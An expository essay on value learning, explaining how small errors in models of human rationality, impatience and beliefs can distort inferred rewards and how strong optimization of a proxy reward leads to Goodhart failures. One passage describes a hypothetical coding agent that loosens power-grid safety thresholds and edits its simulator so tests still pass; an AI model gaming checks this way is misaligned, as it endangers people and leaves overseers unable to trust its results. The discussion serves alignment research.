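# Small errors in models of human rationality and strong optimization of learned values

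## How values are inferred from behaviour, and where a small error can grow

Value learning is a family of methods by which an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements, and then acts on the result. Engineers use it because a good objective is hard to write by hand. But people forget, put things off and misjudge odds, so their behaviour does not always reflect what they want. A system that uses these methods, a *value learner*, therefore has to assume something about how people err, and since nobody has a complete account of human psychology, the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a slight error in this assumption can produce a large error in the inferred values. A further question is how much damage an error in the values does when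 the system pursues those values very hard.

Retirement saving shows why it is difficult to infer values from behaviour. In *Defined Contribution Pensions*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002) surveyed employees of a large American food company about their 401(k) plan, a workplace retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. They then checked 195 usable answers against the company's records. Out of every 100 respondents, 68 said they were saving too little. Of those 68, 24 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, but three of those 24 did so within four months of the survey.

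Perhaps the other 21 prefer to spend now and didn't mean what they said, or perhaps they want to save but never get round to it. A value learner managing their pay would leave the contributions alone in the first case and raise them in the second. Choi and colleagues warn that it is unclear what people mean when they say they save too little. But other evidence in the study does suggest that saving behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. Three companies began to enrol new employees automatically, leaving them free to opt out. Six months into the job, 86 to 96 per cent of the people hired under the new rule were in the plan, against 26 to 43 per cent of those hired earlier. A learner that took each choice at face value would conclude, implausibly, that the newcomers cared roughly two or three times as much about old age.

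### From wants to behaviour and back

A *reward function* gives each outcome or step a number for how good it is. The employee's own reward function is the *true reward*, and the learner's estimate of it is the *inferred reward*. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *return* of a policy π, written J(π), is the total reward it collects on average, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *human model* is the learner's assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour, including their biases. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the human model to look for reward functions that would have produced the observed behaviour. *Misspecification* is any difference between the human model and the way the person really chooses.

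The standard human model is *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and mistakes occur at random. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use, a person picks option c from a set of options with probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β says how rational the person is. At zero the choice is completely random, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out. If saving is worth one unit more than spending, someone with β = 1 saves 73 per cent of the time and someone with β = 3 saves 95 per cent of the time. For tasks with many steps, the long-run value of an action takes the place of r(c).

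Jeon and colleagues showed that many kinds of human feedback fit this formula. It treats a demonstration as a choice among everything the person could have done, and a comparison as a choice between the two options shown. Comparisons matter most in practice, because developers of language models use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), noisy rationality remains the standard assumption in RLHF, with β usually a single fixed number.

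The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer rewards from choices. The probability of a reward function given the choices is proportional to the probability of the choices given that reward function, times its prior probability. If we treat the 24 employees who planned to save more as one person choosing 24 times, that person chose to save more three times and to leave things as they were 21 times. Noisy rationality fits best when exp(β·d) = 21/3 = 7, where d is the reward advantage of leaving things as they were. So d is about 1.95/β, which is positive whatever β the learner assumes. Because the model allows for random mistakes but not for a consistent tendency to choose the worse option, the learner interprets a habit of delay as a preference for not saving.

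Noisy rationality is a reasonable model when people's errors are random. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the model that assumes the least about a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best. Problems arise when biases push choices in the same direction every time.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a learner cannot infer both a person's biases and their reward function from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer can see only the policy π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since one can choose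 the planner that always outputs π. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner has perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment.

Three degenerate pairs fit any policy perfectly. We write R_π for the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The table compares these pairs with the explanation most people would give for an employee who means to save but doesn't.

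| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What a system maximizing that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | Keep the employee doing exactly what they do now |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | Prevent whatever the employee does, paying the rent included |
| Indifferent | Produces π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |
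| Procrastinating | Plans sensibly but puts off effort | Values a secure old age | Raise the contributions |

All four rows predict the same conduct on every payday.

The usual way to choose among theories that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and reward. Any pair (p, R) that fits yields π by the short operation of applying p to R, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. A short program can also build each degenerate pair from π, so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a fitting explanation can be. A preference for simplicity also cannot distinguish a person's true reward from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) and takes only a few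 more symbols to specify.

The true pair is probably not among the simplest, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this and don't prove it. A realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is and where it operates, which makes the program long. Their example is anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could rig a language in which the true pair is the shortest string. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict themselves to "reasonable" languages and admit that nobody has settled what that means.

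The theorem concerns a learner that assumes nothing, or nothing beyond simplicity. Whatever policy such a learner follows, some reward function that fits all the evidence makes the loss at least half of the worst possible. But people routinely infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they did not get from the behaviour itself. A designer can build such assumptions into a learner too. The theorem establishes that part of the human model must come from outside the behavioural data, so a good fit to those data cannot show that the model is correct. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) draws much the same conclusion, that methods using behaviour alone inevitably rest on strong assumptions about how rewards turn into behaviour. The theorem does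 not show that small errors are dangerous, since the anti-rational planner is about as far from real psychology as a planner can be.

More data of the same kind cannot repair an error of this sort. For two explanations A and B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

If A and B predict the same behaviour, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many observations we make, so the odds between them never move from the prior odds. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when two reward functions lead to the same policy, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimator can distinguish them.

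Physicists can use either of two theories that make the same predictions, because predictions are all they need. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, gives the example of a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations prescribe. A value learner, however, goes on to maximize the reward in its explanation of behaviour, and explanations that predict the same behaviour can contain enormously different rewards. A comment under the post describes two learners that can both predict everything people actually do. One concludes that people who drink coffee every morning would rather not, and that the habit is a weakness. The other concludes that people want heroin and are mistaken not to try it, since anyone who tried it would behave as though they wanted more.

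Other kinds of data can help. Watching employees under a new default separates a planner that follows defaults from one that serves a love of spending, but it does not separate a planner-reward pair from its sign-flipped twin, which predicts the same behaviour under every default. Survey answers also help if the learner assumes that complaints about saving too little reflect the true reward, which adds another assumption to its model of humans. Economists have met the same obstacle in their version of the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewards and beliefs are recoverable only under strong prior assumptions that are hard to verify, but also that approximately correct assumptions have led to accurate predictions in new circumstances. This is encouraging, but predicting behaviour is easier than recovering the reward, which cannot be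 observed. Steinhardt and Evans note in a post on value learning that machine learning is good at accuracy on signals it can observe and has less to offer on variables it cannot.

### Two links, and what counts as small

A wrong model of a person causes harm through two links. In the *inference link*, an error in the model becomes an error in the inferred reward. In the *optimization link*, the error in the inferred reward becomes *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best available policy. Distinguishing the links is useful because either can shrink or magnify an error.

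Misjudging β is the least harmful error in inferring rewards from behaviour. The noisy-rationality formula depends on the reward only through the product β·r, so a learner that assumes half the true β infers a reward twice the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when demonstrators are more or less random than the learner assumes, the mistake only rescales the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so a system that fully maximizes the doubled reward still follows a policy that is optimal under the true one.

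Regret can overstate harm, because a system can fall far short of the best policy and still leave everyone better off. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore counts a result as harmful only if its value is lower than people would have had with no system deployed. A harmful result need not be a catastrophe (the paper's example is a robot that knocks over a vase), so the paper grades harm by how far the value falls from that baseline towards the value of a world that has nothing to do with human preferences. High regret is thus necessary but not sufficient for catastrophe.

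An error can be small in at least four senses. A parameter of the human model can be slightly off, such as a discount factor of 0.95 when the true value is 0.96. The predicted behaviour can be slightly off, and by that standard the anti-rational pair has no error. The inferred reward can be slightly off on average over some set of situations, which allows huge errors in rare ones. Or the inferred reward can be at most slightly off in every situation, so that even the worst-case error is small. This last sense guarantees a small average error, but none of the other three guarantees a small worst-case error. The size of an error in the reward also depends on the distance measure used to compare reward functions. Skalse and Abate reject the ordinary squared-difference distance, which can place very dissimilar reward functions close together. They favour STARC distance, which runs from 0 for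 the same ranking of policies to 1 for the opposite ranking and bounds worst-case regret.

*Optimization strength* is how far a system moves from its ordinary behaviour, called the *base policy* π₀, towards whatever scores highest on its reward. For a language model, the base policy usually means the answers it gave before training on the reward. Researchers measure this distance in three related ways. One is an inverse temperature λ, which reweights the base policy so that the probability of an output y is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(λ·r(y)). This is the noisy-rationality formula again, applied to the machine's choices instead of a person's. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and as λ grows the probability concentrates on the top-scoring outputs. Doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so a misjudged β can still do some harm in a system that optimizes only part of the way.

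Another measure is *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Designers often cap it at a KL budget K. The third is the N in *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that best-of-N has a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. Earlier work had treated this bound as the exact value, but the actual divergence can be far lower. With only two possible answers, equally likely, it never exceeds log 2, about 0.7, however many candidates the system draws.

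None of these measures works in every case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that KL divergence gives clear trends within a single optimization method but advises against using it to compare methods. A policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, and even a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour.

### What an error in the reward can cost

There is a simple guarantee for the optimization link. Suppose that for every policy the inferred return Ĵ(π) lies within e of the true return J(π). Let π* be the policy that is truly best and π̂ the policy that scores best on the inferred reward. Then

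J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − e ≥ Ĵ(π*) − e ≥ J(π*) − 2e.

The outer steps use the assumption about e, and the middle step uses only the fact that π̂ scores at least as well as π* on the inferred reward. Full optimization therefore loses at most 2e of true reward compared with π*, however capable the optimizer is. This bound can't be improved in general. If two policies have true rewards of 2e and 0 but both have an inferred reward of e, the optimizer may pick the one with a true reward of 0. The same steps work under a KL budget if π* is the best policy within the budget, and e then only has to bound the error for policies the budget allows.

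Long horizons weaken the guarantee somewhat. A reward that is off by at most ε at each step can change the return by up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99. But if the error in the return is small for every policy, it stays small under any amount of optimization. A catastrophe can occur only if the error is small by one measure but large somewhere that optimization can reach.

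The savers can serve as a toy example with real percentages and invented rewards. The food company's plan allowed pre-tax contributions of up to 12 per cent of salary. Respondents thought on average that about 14 per cent would be ideal, and those who felt they saved too little were contributing 5.8 per cent. In this example, the true reward rises by one for each percentage point up to 14 and falls by one for each point beyond that, because employees also need money for expenses such as rent. A learner correctly models employees as putting off saving, but it treats delay as a pull towards spending at every contribution level. It infers a reward that rises by one per point with no upper limit.

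The inferred reward is exactly right for every contribution the plan permits, so a test on existing behaviour would have found no error. Doubling the 5.8 per cent contribution doubles the true reward too. Beyond 14 per cent the true and inferred rewards diverge, and somewhat above 22 per cent the employees are worse off than if nobody had deployed the learner. At 100 per cent the inferred reward is 100 and the true reward is −72. The 2e bound still holds there but gives no reassurance, because e is 172 and the bound would allow a regret of 344, while the actual regret is 86.

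This is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A *proxy reward* is the reward a system actually optimizes when it differs from the true one. It can track the true reward well over ordinary behaviour, but strong optimization then moves the system out of the region where it does. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the proxy as a mixture, α·q + (1 − α)·s, of true quality q and a spurious feature s that happened to win approval in the training data. Even with α at 0.9, an output that gives up one unit of q gets a higher proxy reward if it gains more than nine units of s. Whether a weight of 0.1 on s is a small error therefore depends on how much s can increase.

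In language-model experiments, true reward tends to rise and then fall as optimization increases. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes earlier work in which the gain grows like the square root of the KL budget K up to some point, then stalls or declines. The paper explains the square root with a model in which the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with spread σ. In this model, a budget of K yields a gain of at most σ√(2K), even for a system that knows the true reward. The number M of human comparisons used to learn the proxy sets a second ceiling, which grows only with the square root of log M. The paper recommends increasing K in step with log M, so a thousandfold increase in data justifies about 7 more units of KL divergence. However, it assumes that the comparisons come either from a flawless judge or from a noisily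 rational one. The human model is correct in this setting, and the only problem is too little data, which more comparisons can fix, though they would not fix a misspecified human model.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to very capable systems. Under their assumptions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from the agent's competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less competent agent could hardly get such a change accepted. They prove that full optimization would be safe only with a proxy that contains a vast amount of information about the true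 reward. The main theorem assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other, which surely overstates the problem. However, they argue that a version with clusters of similar outcomes leads to much the same conclusion.

The same paper has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the true reward, some proxy within that limit does better than the baseline when optimized at some limited strength λ. The theorem doesn't show how to find that strength. For the savers, any contribution between 5.8 and about 22 per cent is an improvement, but nobody could work out the upper figure by watching people choose contributions between 0 and 12 per cent.

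## A learner that gets a person's impatience slightly wrong

A human model must specify how much a person minds waiting, usually with a discount factor γ. Someone with a factor of 0.90 values a reward one step away at nine-tenths of the same reward now. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. The factor a learner assumes will therefore almost certainly be slightly wrong.

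Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, nothing guarantees that the inferred reward resembles the true one. A year earlier, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they had proved that a learner needs the exact discount factor to be sure of inferring a reward with exactly the right best policies. They had presumed, without analysing the case, that a nearly correct factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, which the 2024 result contradicts.

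### Robustness within a given error

Skalse and Abate treat a human model as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the policy the model predicts. A second function, g, returns the policy the person actually follows, and the model is misspecified when f and g differ. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) in full, without sampling error, and infers some reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*).

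For a chosen distance d between reward functions, f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are different functions.

The first condition is the most important, since it means that whatever the learner infers from real behaviour lies within ε of the truth. The second requires the same accuracy when the model is correct. Without it, a model that predicts the same behaviour for two very different rewards could pass because the real person happens never to behave that way. The third ensures that some reward function can explain any behaviour the learner observes, and the fourth only ensures that there is an error to study. The conditions cover all pairs of reward functions,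 so one bad pair is enough for a model to fail.

### A distance that ignores harmless differences

The definition needs a distance between two reward functions that is small when it would be safe to optimize one in place of the other. Many differences between reward functions don't matter here because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that there are exactly three kinds of such differences, which can be combined.

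*Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. It takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, each Φ term cancels against the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀) for the starting state s₀. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. For example, suppose we add 0.9 to the reward for one step and subtract 1 from the reward for the next. For a person with a discount factor γ of 0.90, the two changes cancel, so the person has no reason to act differently.

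*Redistribution over next states* moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action without changing the expected reward. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, we can add 5 to the reward for one and subtract 5 from the reward for the other. The last kind of harmless difference comes from multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

The STARC distance removes these differences before it compares anything. Its name is short for "standardised reward comparison", and there is a family of such distances. The version that Skalse and Abate mainly use takes three steps:

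1. Among all the reward functions that shaping and redistribution can produce from R, find the smallest one, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
2. Divide it by its size, so that the result has length 1. (A reward function that is indifferent between all policies reduces to zero and stays there.)
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

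The distance between two reward functions runs from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as very large, the point where two reward functions are nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. But by their formula, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and perpendicular reward functions are about 0.71 apart. An error of 0.5 is still large, because it is also the distance between any reward function that ranks some policies above others and one that ranks all policies equally.

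The distance d between the true and inferred rewards bounds regret from both sides. Suppose the inferred reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, and a system moves from π₁ to π₂. The true loss from this move is at most U·d, measured as a share of the gap between the truly best and truly worst policies. Some move of this kind always loses at least L·d. The constants U and L are positive and can depend on the environment, but not on the two reward functions. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The lower bound doesn't show that a strong optimizer would lose this much, because it might not make the move that causes the loss.

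### Any error in the discount factor

The main theorem on impatience concerns a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor for a person. If a human model's predictions stay the same under potential shaping, the model is not ε-robust to this error for any ε below 0.5. Perfect rationality, noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy, a close relative of noisy rationality, are all invariant to potential shaping in this way, and most models with a fixed discount factor should be too. The environment only has to be one in which actions sometimes affect what happens next. The theorem holds for an error of any size, so it applies to discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 as much as to 0.90 and 0.50.

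A small environment, adapted from one in Skalse and Abate, shows how this can happen. A person can go straight to a destination for a reward of 0, or take a detour that gives a reward of a immediately and b one step later. The detour is worth a + γb, where γ is the person's discount factor. The true γ is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.91. The designer has given the learner the correct value of b. The learner infers the detour's value to the person from how often they take it, then solves for a.

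| | Small rewards | Large rewards that nearly cancel |
|---|---|---|
| True a and b | −0.4 and 1 | −895 and 1,000 |
| Value of the detour to the person, at 0.90 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Inferred a, assuming 0.91 | −0.41 | −905 |
| Value of the detour under the inferred reward, at 0.90 | 0.49 | −5 |
| Preferred route under the inferred reward, at 0.90 | Detour (correct) | Direct (wrong) |

The learner fits the behaviour perfectly in both columns. The error in a is 2.5 per cent in the first column and 1.1 per cent in the second, but only the second reverses the preferred route. The learner overvalues the delayed reward by 0.01·b and compensates by lowering a by the same amount. This is harmless if the detour is clearly good or clearly bad. It reverses the preferred route when a large cost and a large benefit almost cancel, because the error is then larger than the difference between them. Because the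 example contains only one choice between two routes, the STARC distance at 0.90 is 0 in the first column and 1 in the second.

Here the learner had the correct b. If it has to infer both a and b, even the person with small rewards is at risk. Their behaviour fits any a and b for which a + 0.91·b = 0.5, such as a = −909.5 and b = 1,000. With 0.90 in place of 0.91, those values make the detour worth −9.5. A system that used this reward would give up something the person values at 9 to avoid a detour the person mildly prefers.

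The general proof uses the same trick. Suppose one reward function pays 91 on the first step of the detour and −100 on the second, and its opposite pays −91 and then 100. At a discount factor of 0.91, both make the detour worth 0, so they lead to the same behaviour. At 0.90, the first makes it worth 1 and the second makes it worth −1, so they rank the routes in opposite order and the distance between them is 1. Skalse and Abate show that such a pair exists in every environment the theorem covers.

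The result depends on the discount factor we use to evaluate the rewards. If it differs from the learner's, the learner's model predicts the same behaviour for two opposite reward functions, which violates the second condition for every ε below 1. If it equals the learner's, it must differ from the person's, so the person would behave identically under two opposite reward functions. The learner infers only one reward function from that behaviour, and since the two opposite functions are 1 apart, the inferred one must be at least 0.5 from one of them, which is where the theorem's 0.5 comes from.

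### When the error cancels

The system in the table takes the wrong route because it learned the reward with a discount factor of 0.91 and then planned with 0.90. A learner that also plans at 0.91 would get −905 + 910 = 5 and take the detour, as the person does, because the two errors cancel. More generally, if both the person and the human model are noisily rational, the person's most frequent action in each situation is also the best action under the inferred reward at the learner's own discount factor. A system that stays in the same environment and keeps its own discount factor will therefore choose what the person would choose if their choices had no noise.

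But there is little point in learning someone's values only to repeat their choices in a setting where they have already made them. Suppose that a new version of the detour pays 900 immediately in place of 1,000 later. The person would gain 5 by taking it. The system, which has learned that the first step costs 905, calculates −5 and refuses. No discounting enters this calculation, so nothing is left to cancel the error. Skalse and Abate prove that transfer is a problem even for a correct human model: none of the standard models guarantees that a reward learned in one environment has the right best policies in another where actions have different effects. (Errors about how a person thinks the world works cause related trouble.)

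### Errors that leave the ranking intact

By contrast, a wrong β under noisy rationality only rescales the inferred reward, so the STARC distance from the truth is 0 however large the error. Skalse and Abate (2023) show that this holds even if the true β depends arbitrarily on the person's reward function. They also prove that if the inferred reward must rank every policy correctly, a wrong β is the only error to which noisy rationality is robust.

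More errors are harmless if the learner only has to identify the best policies correctly. It can then do so for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. Someone who is careful at work and careless at home meets this condition, although no single β describes them. A different discount factor can violate it, because the action the person takes most often will sometimes be a poor one under the discount factor the learner assumes. Noisy rationality is still an improvement on perfect rationality, which is not robust to any error by either standard.

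Even the guarantee for β covers only the environment in which the learner watched the person. If the learner in the second column assumes the right discount factor but half the true β, it values the detour at 10 instead of 5. With b fixed at 1,000, it then infers an immediate cost of 890 when the true cost is 895, so it would wrongly accept a payment of 892 to incur that cost.

### How much a worst case proves

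The theorem covers every conceivable reward function, including one with rewards of −909.5 and 1,000, which is arguably not a sensible reading of someone who slightly prefers a detour. Most learners would favour smaller numbers that fit equally well. Skalse and Abate accept that their definition is a worst-case one, and suggest considering only a set of plausible reward functions to remove artificial counterexamples. If the true reward function is in that set with high probability, and the learner chooses only from the set, then robustness within the set gives accuracy with the same high probability.

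They have a good answer to weaker versions of this reply. Assuming only that the true reward is reasonable doesn't help, because when a reward is learned at one discount factor and used at another, for every true reward there is another reward that fits the same behaviour but is very far from it. Giving the learner a sensible rule for choosing among the rewards that fit doesn't help much either. If two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be as far as 1 apart, the learner's choice will be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them, whatever the rule. The restriction has to cover both the true reward and the learner's choice, and the designer has to be right that the true reward is in the restricted set.

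Restrictions of this kind can work. For example, the 2023 paper says the negative result no longer applies to reward functions that reward only a single transition. Skalse and Abate explain that the discount factor then has no effect on which policies are best. This holds when every route is certain to reach the rewarded transition. Otherwise, impatience still matters when choosing between a fast route that might fail and a slower one that is certain to succeed. With only one reward, there are no large costs and benefits to cancel each other, which fits the diagnosis from the detour.

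A designer can impose a milder restriction by supplying the correct b. In the detour example, the inferred reward then leads to the wrong route at 0.90 only if the detour is worth between 0 and 0.01·b to the person. If all values between −b and b are equally likely, this happens once in 200 cases, and the average loss over all cases is b/40,000. Halving the error in the discount factor halves the frequency of mistakes and cuts the average loss to a quarter. So under this assumption a small error about impatience causes only a small average loss, much as a linear bound limits the damage from one form of myopia. This result depends on the assumption about which values are likely, which would fail for a learner that mostly watched people make close decisions about large sums. Those are also the decisions for which people are most likely to want help.

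Another reason to be cautious about reading the theorem as a prediction of disaster is that STARC distance measures loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst available policies, and that gap may be tiny. In the second column, the system loses everything at stake in the choice of route, but that is only 5 in an environment with rewards of about 1,000. When the learner has the right b, the loss from a wrong choice of route can never exceed 0.01·b.

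A companion result in the 2024 paper has the same feature. Skalse and Abate prove that no human model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward is robust to small changes in the observed policy. This is because a person with a very slight preference for the detour behaves almost exactly like someone with a very slight preference against it. With a β of 1 and a b of 1,000, a person for whom a is −899.99 takes the detour 50.25 per cent of the time, and a person for whom it is −900.01 does so 49.75 per cent of the time. Their rankings are opposite and the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1, but if a learner confused them, either person would lose only a hundredth of a unit. Excluding reward functions that are close to zero does not help, since potential shaping can make the individual rewards arbitrarily large without changing anyone's behaviour.

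The loss becomes large when an exaggerated inference about one choice spreads to others, as with the system that gave up 9 units to avoid the detour. Skalse and Abate note that the distortion can be made to dominate the rest of the reward function. Their theorem shows that a human model with nearly correct parameters need not give nearly correct values. Whether real learning methods ever produce distortions that large is an empirical question the theorem doesn't answer.

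### Which discount factor is the right one

The standard so far has been the person's own factor of 0.90. That makes sense if impatience is part of what people want, and someone who would rather have 900 now than 1,001 next year is not obviously making a mistake. But many of the employees in the retirement survey said they were saving too little, and if they meant it, their impatience looks more like a bias that a value learner should correct for. Behaviour alone cannot settle which view is right because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, a strong preference for the present can be part of either the reward or the planner.

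The theorem holds whichever discount factor we choose as the standard, because the person and the learner have different factors and at least one must differ from the standard. The choice still matters, because a designer who treats impatience as a bias deliberately uses two factors, one to interpret the person's behaviour and a higher one to act on their behalf. Skalse and Abate show that a reward learned at one factor and used at another can be at the maximum distance of 1 from the true reward, even if the learner has the person's factor exactly right.

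The detour again shows why. Suppose the learner correctly assumes a discount factor of 0.90 but isn't given b. It finds that the detour is worth 5 to the person. This fits an investment that costs 895 now and returns 1,000 later, but it also fits a loan that provides 905 now and costs 1,000 later. Both are worth 5 at 0.90, so they lead to the same behaviour. A system that acts for the person at a more patient 0.99 will value the investment at 95 and the loan at −85. It will press the person to take the detour in the first case and steer them away from it in the second, but it can't tell from their choice of route which case it is in. Correcting for impatience therefore requires evidence about the individual rewards, such as what people say about the later payoff when it arrives.

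A person may not have a single discount factor for the learner to get right. Much research in the behavioural sciences suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so that they are most impatient about the immediate future. In a common version, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1/9, a person multiplies the value of a reward by 0.900 for the first step of delay and by a further 0.909 for the second. The person and the learner in the detour differ by about as much, with factors of 0.90 and 0.91. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem has a counterpart for hyperbolic discounting.

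Such a person also makes plans that they later reverse. Suppose that the detour costs 905 and returns 1,000 one step later. One step before the detour, the person values it at −814.5 + 818.2, or about 3.7, and plans to take it. When the moment comes, they value it at −905 + 900 = −5 and decline. The employees who meant to raise their contributions and didn't show the same pattern. A learner could take either the plan or the refusal as the expression of what the person values, and it could not decide between them by measuring the person's discounting more accurately.

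## A learner that misjudges what a person believes or could have done

A person walks to a café and finds it closed. A learner that assumes they knew the opening hours can't explain the trip by a wish for coffee, so it may conclude that they like the walk. Steinhardt and Evans use this example to show what happens when a learner assumes people know something they don't. In another example, someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. They may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation suggests a different preference.

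Misjudging what a person can do causes a similar problem. If a learner wrongly assumes that a person could have taken some action, it may infer that the person strongly values not taking it. In both cases, the learner treats a mistake or a constraint as a preference. Even small errors in its model of the person may be enough to cause this.

### Wrong beliefs about what an action leads to

People choose according to what they expect to happen, so a human model has to include the *dynamics*, the probability that each action leads to each outcome. Suppose a person can decline a gamble and get 0, or accept it and get an outcome worth either 50 or −50 to them. If they think the odds are even, the gamble is worth 0. If they think the odds are 60 to 40 in favour of the good outcome, it is worth 0.6·50 − 0.4·50 = 10. If the outcomes were worth 1 and −1, the same change in the odds would add only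 0.2.

Now suppose that the true odds are 60 to 40, the person thinks they are even, and the learner assumes that the person knows the true odds. The learner sees that the person is indifferent to the gamble. If the designer has told it that the good outcome is worth 50, it infers that the bad one is worth −75, since 0.6·50 − 0.4·75 = 0. A system with this reward would give up 60 to prevent an outcome that is really a loss of 50. If offered the gamble, the system would be indifferent too, although the person would gain 10 on average by accepting. The learner's errors cancel here, as they did for a learner that planned with the discount factor it had learned from, but the system acts as if it shared the person's false belief.

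The general result depends on the fact that redistributing reward over next states preserves an action's expected reward under only one set of odds. If the probability of the first of two outcomes changes from p to q, the expected reward changes by (q − p)·(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two outcomes. As long as p and q differ at all, a large enough gap between r₁ and r₂ can make this change arbitrarily large. If p and q differ by one percentage point, a gap of 1,000 changes the expected reward by 10.

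Skalse and Abate use this to prove a counterpart of their theorem on discount factors. If redistribution doesn't affect a human model's predictions, the model is not ε-robust to any error in the dynamics, for any ε below 0.5. Perfect rationality and noisy rationality both meet this condition, and almost any sensible model should. The result holds even if the error is arbitrarily small and concerns a single action in a single situation.

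Their example is a square grid whose edges wrap around, so someone who walks off one side reappears on the other. A person chooses to go up, down, left or right. On a dry floor, they move in that direction. On a slippery floor, they are equally likely to go straight or to veer along either of the two nearest diagonals. The reward depends only on the direction in which they actually move. The following two reward functions, which both give 0 for a step straight up or down, have the properties that Skalse and Abate describe.

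| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Step straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonal step to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Step straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonal step to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Expected reward for choosing right, slippery floor | 1 | 1 |
| Expected reward for choosing left, slippery floor | −1 | −1 |
| Expected reward for choosing right, dry floor | 1 | −1 |
| Expected reward for choosing left, dry floor | −1 | 1 |

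On a slippery floor, people with these two rewards behave identically. If a person with reward B is on a dry floor but thinks it is slippery, they head right and lose 1 with every step. A learner that assumes the person knows the floor is dry will infer that they like stepping right.

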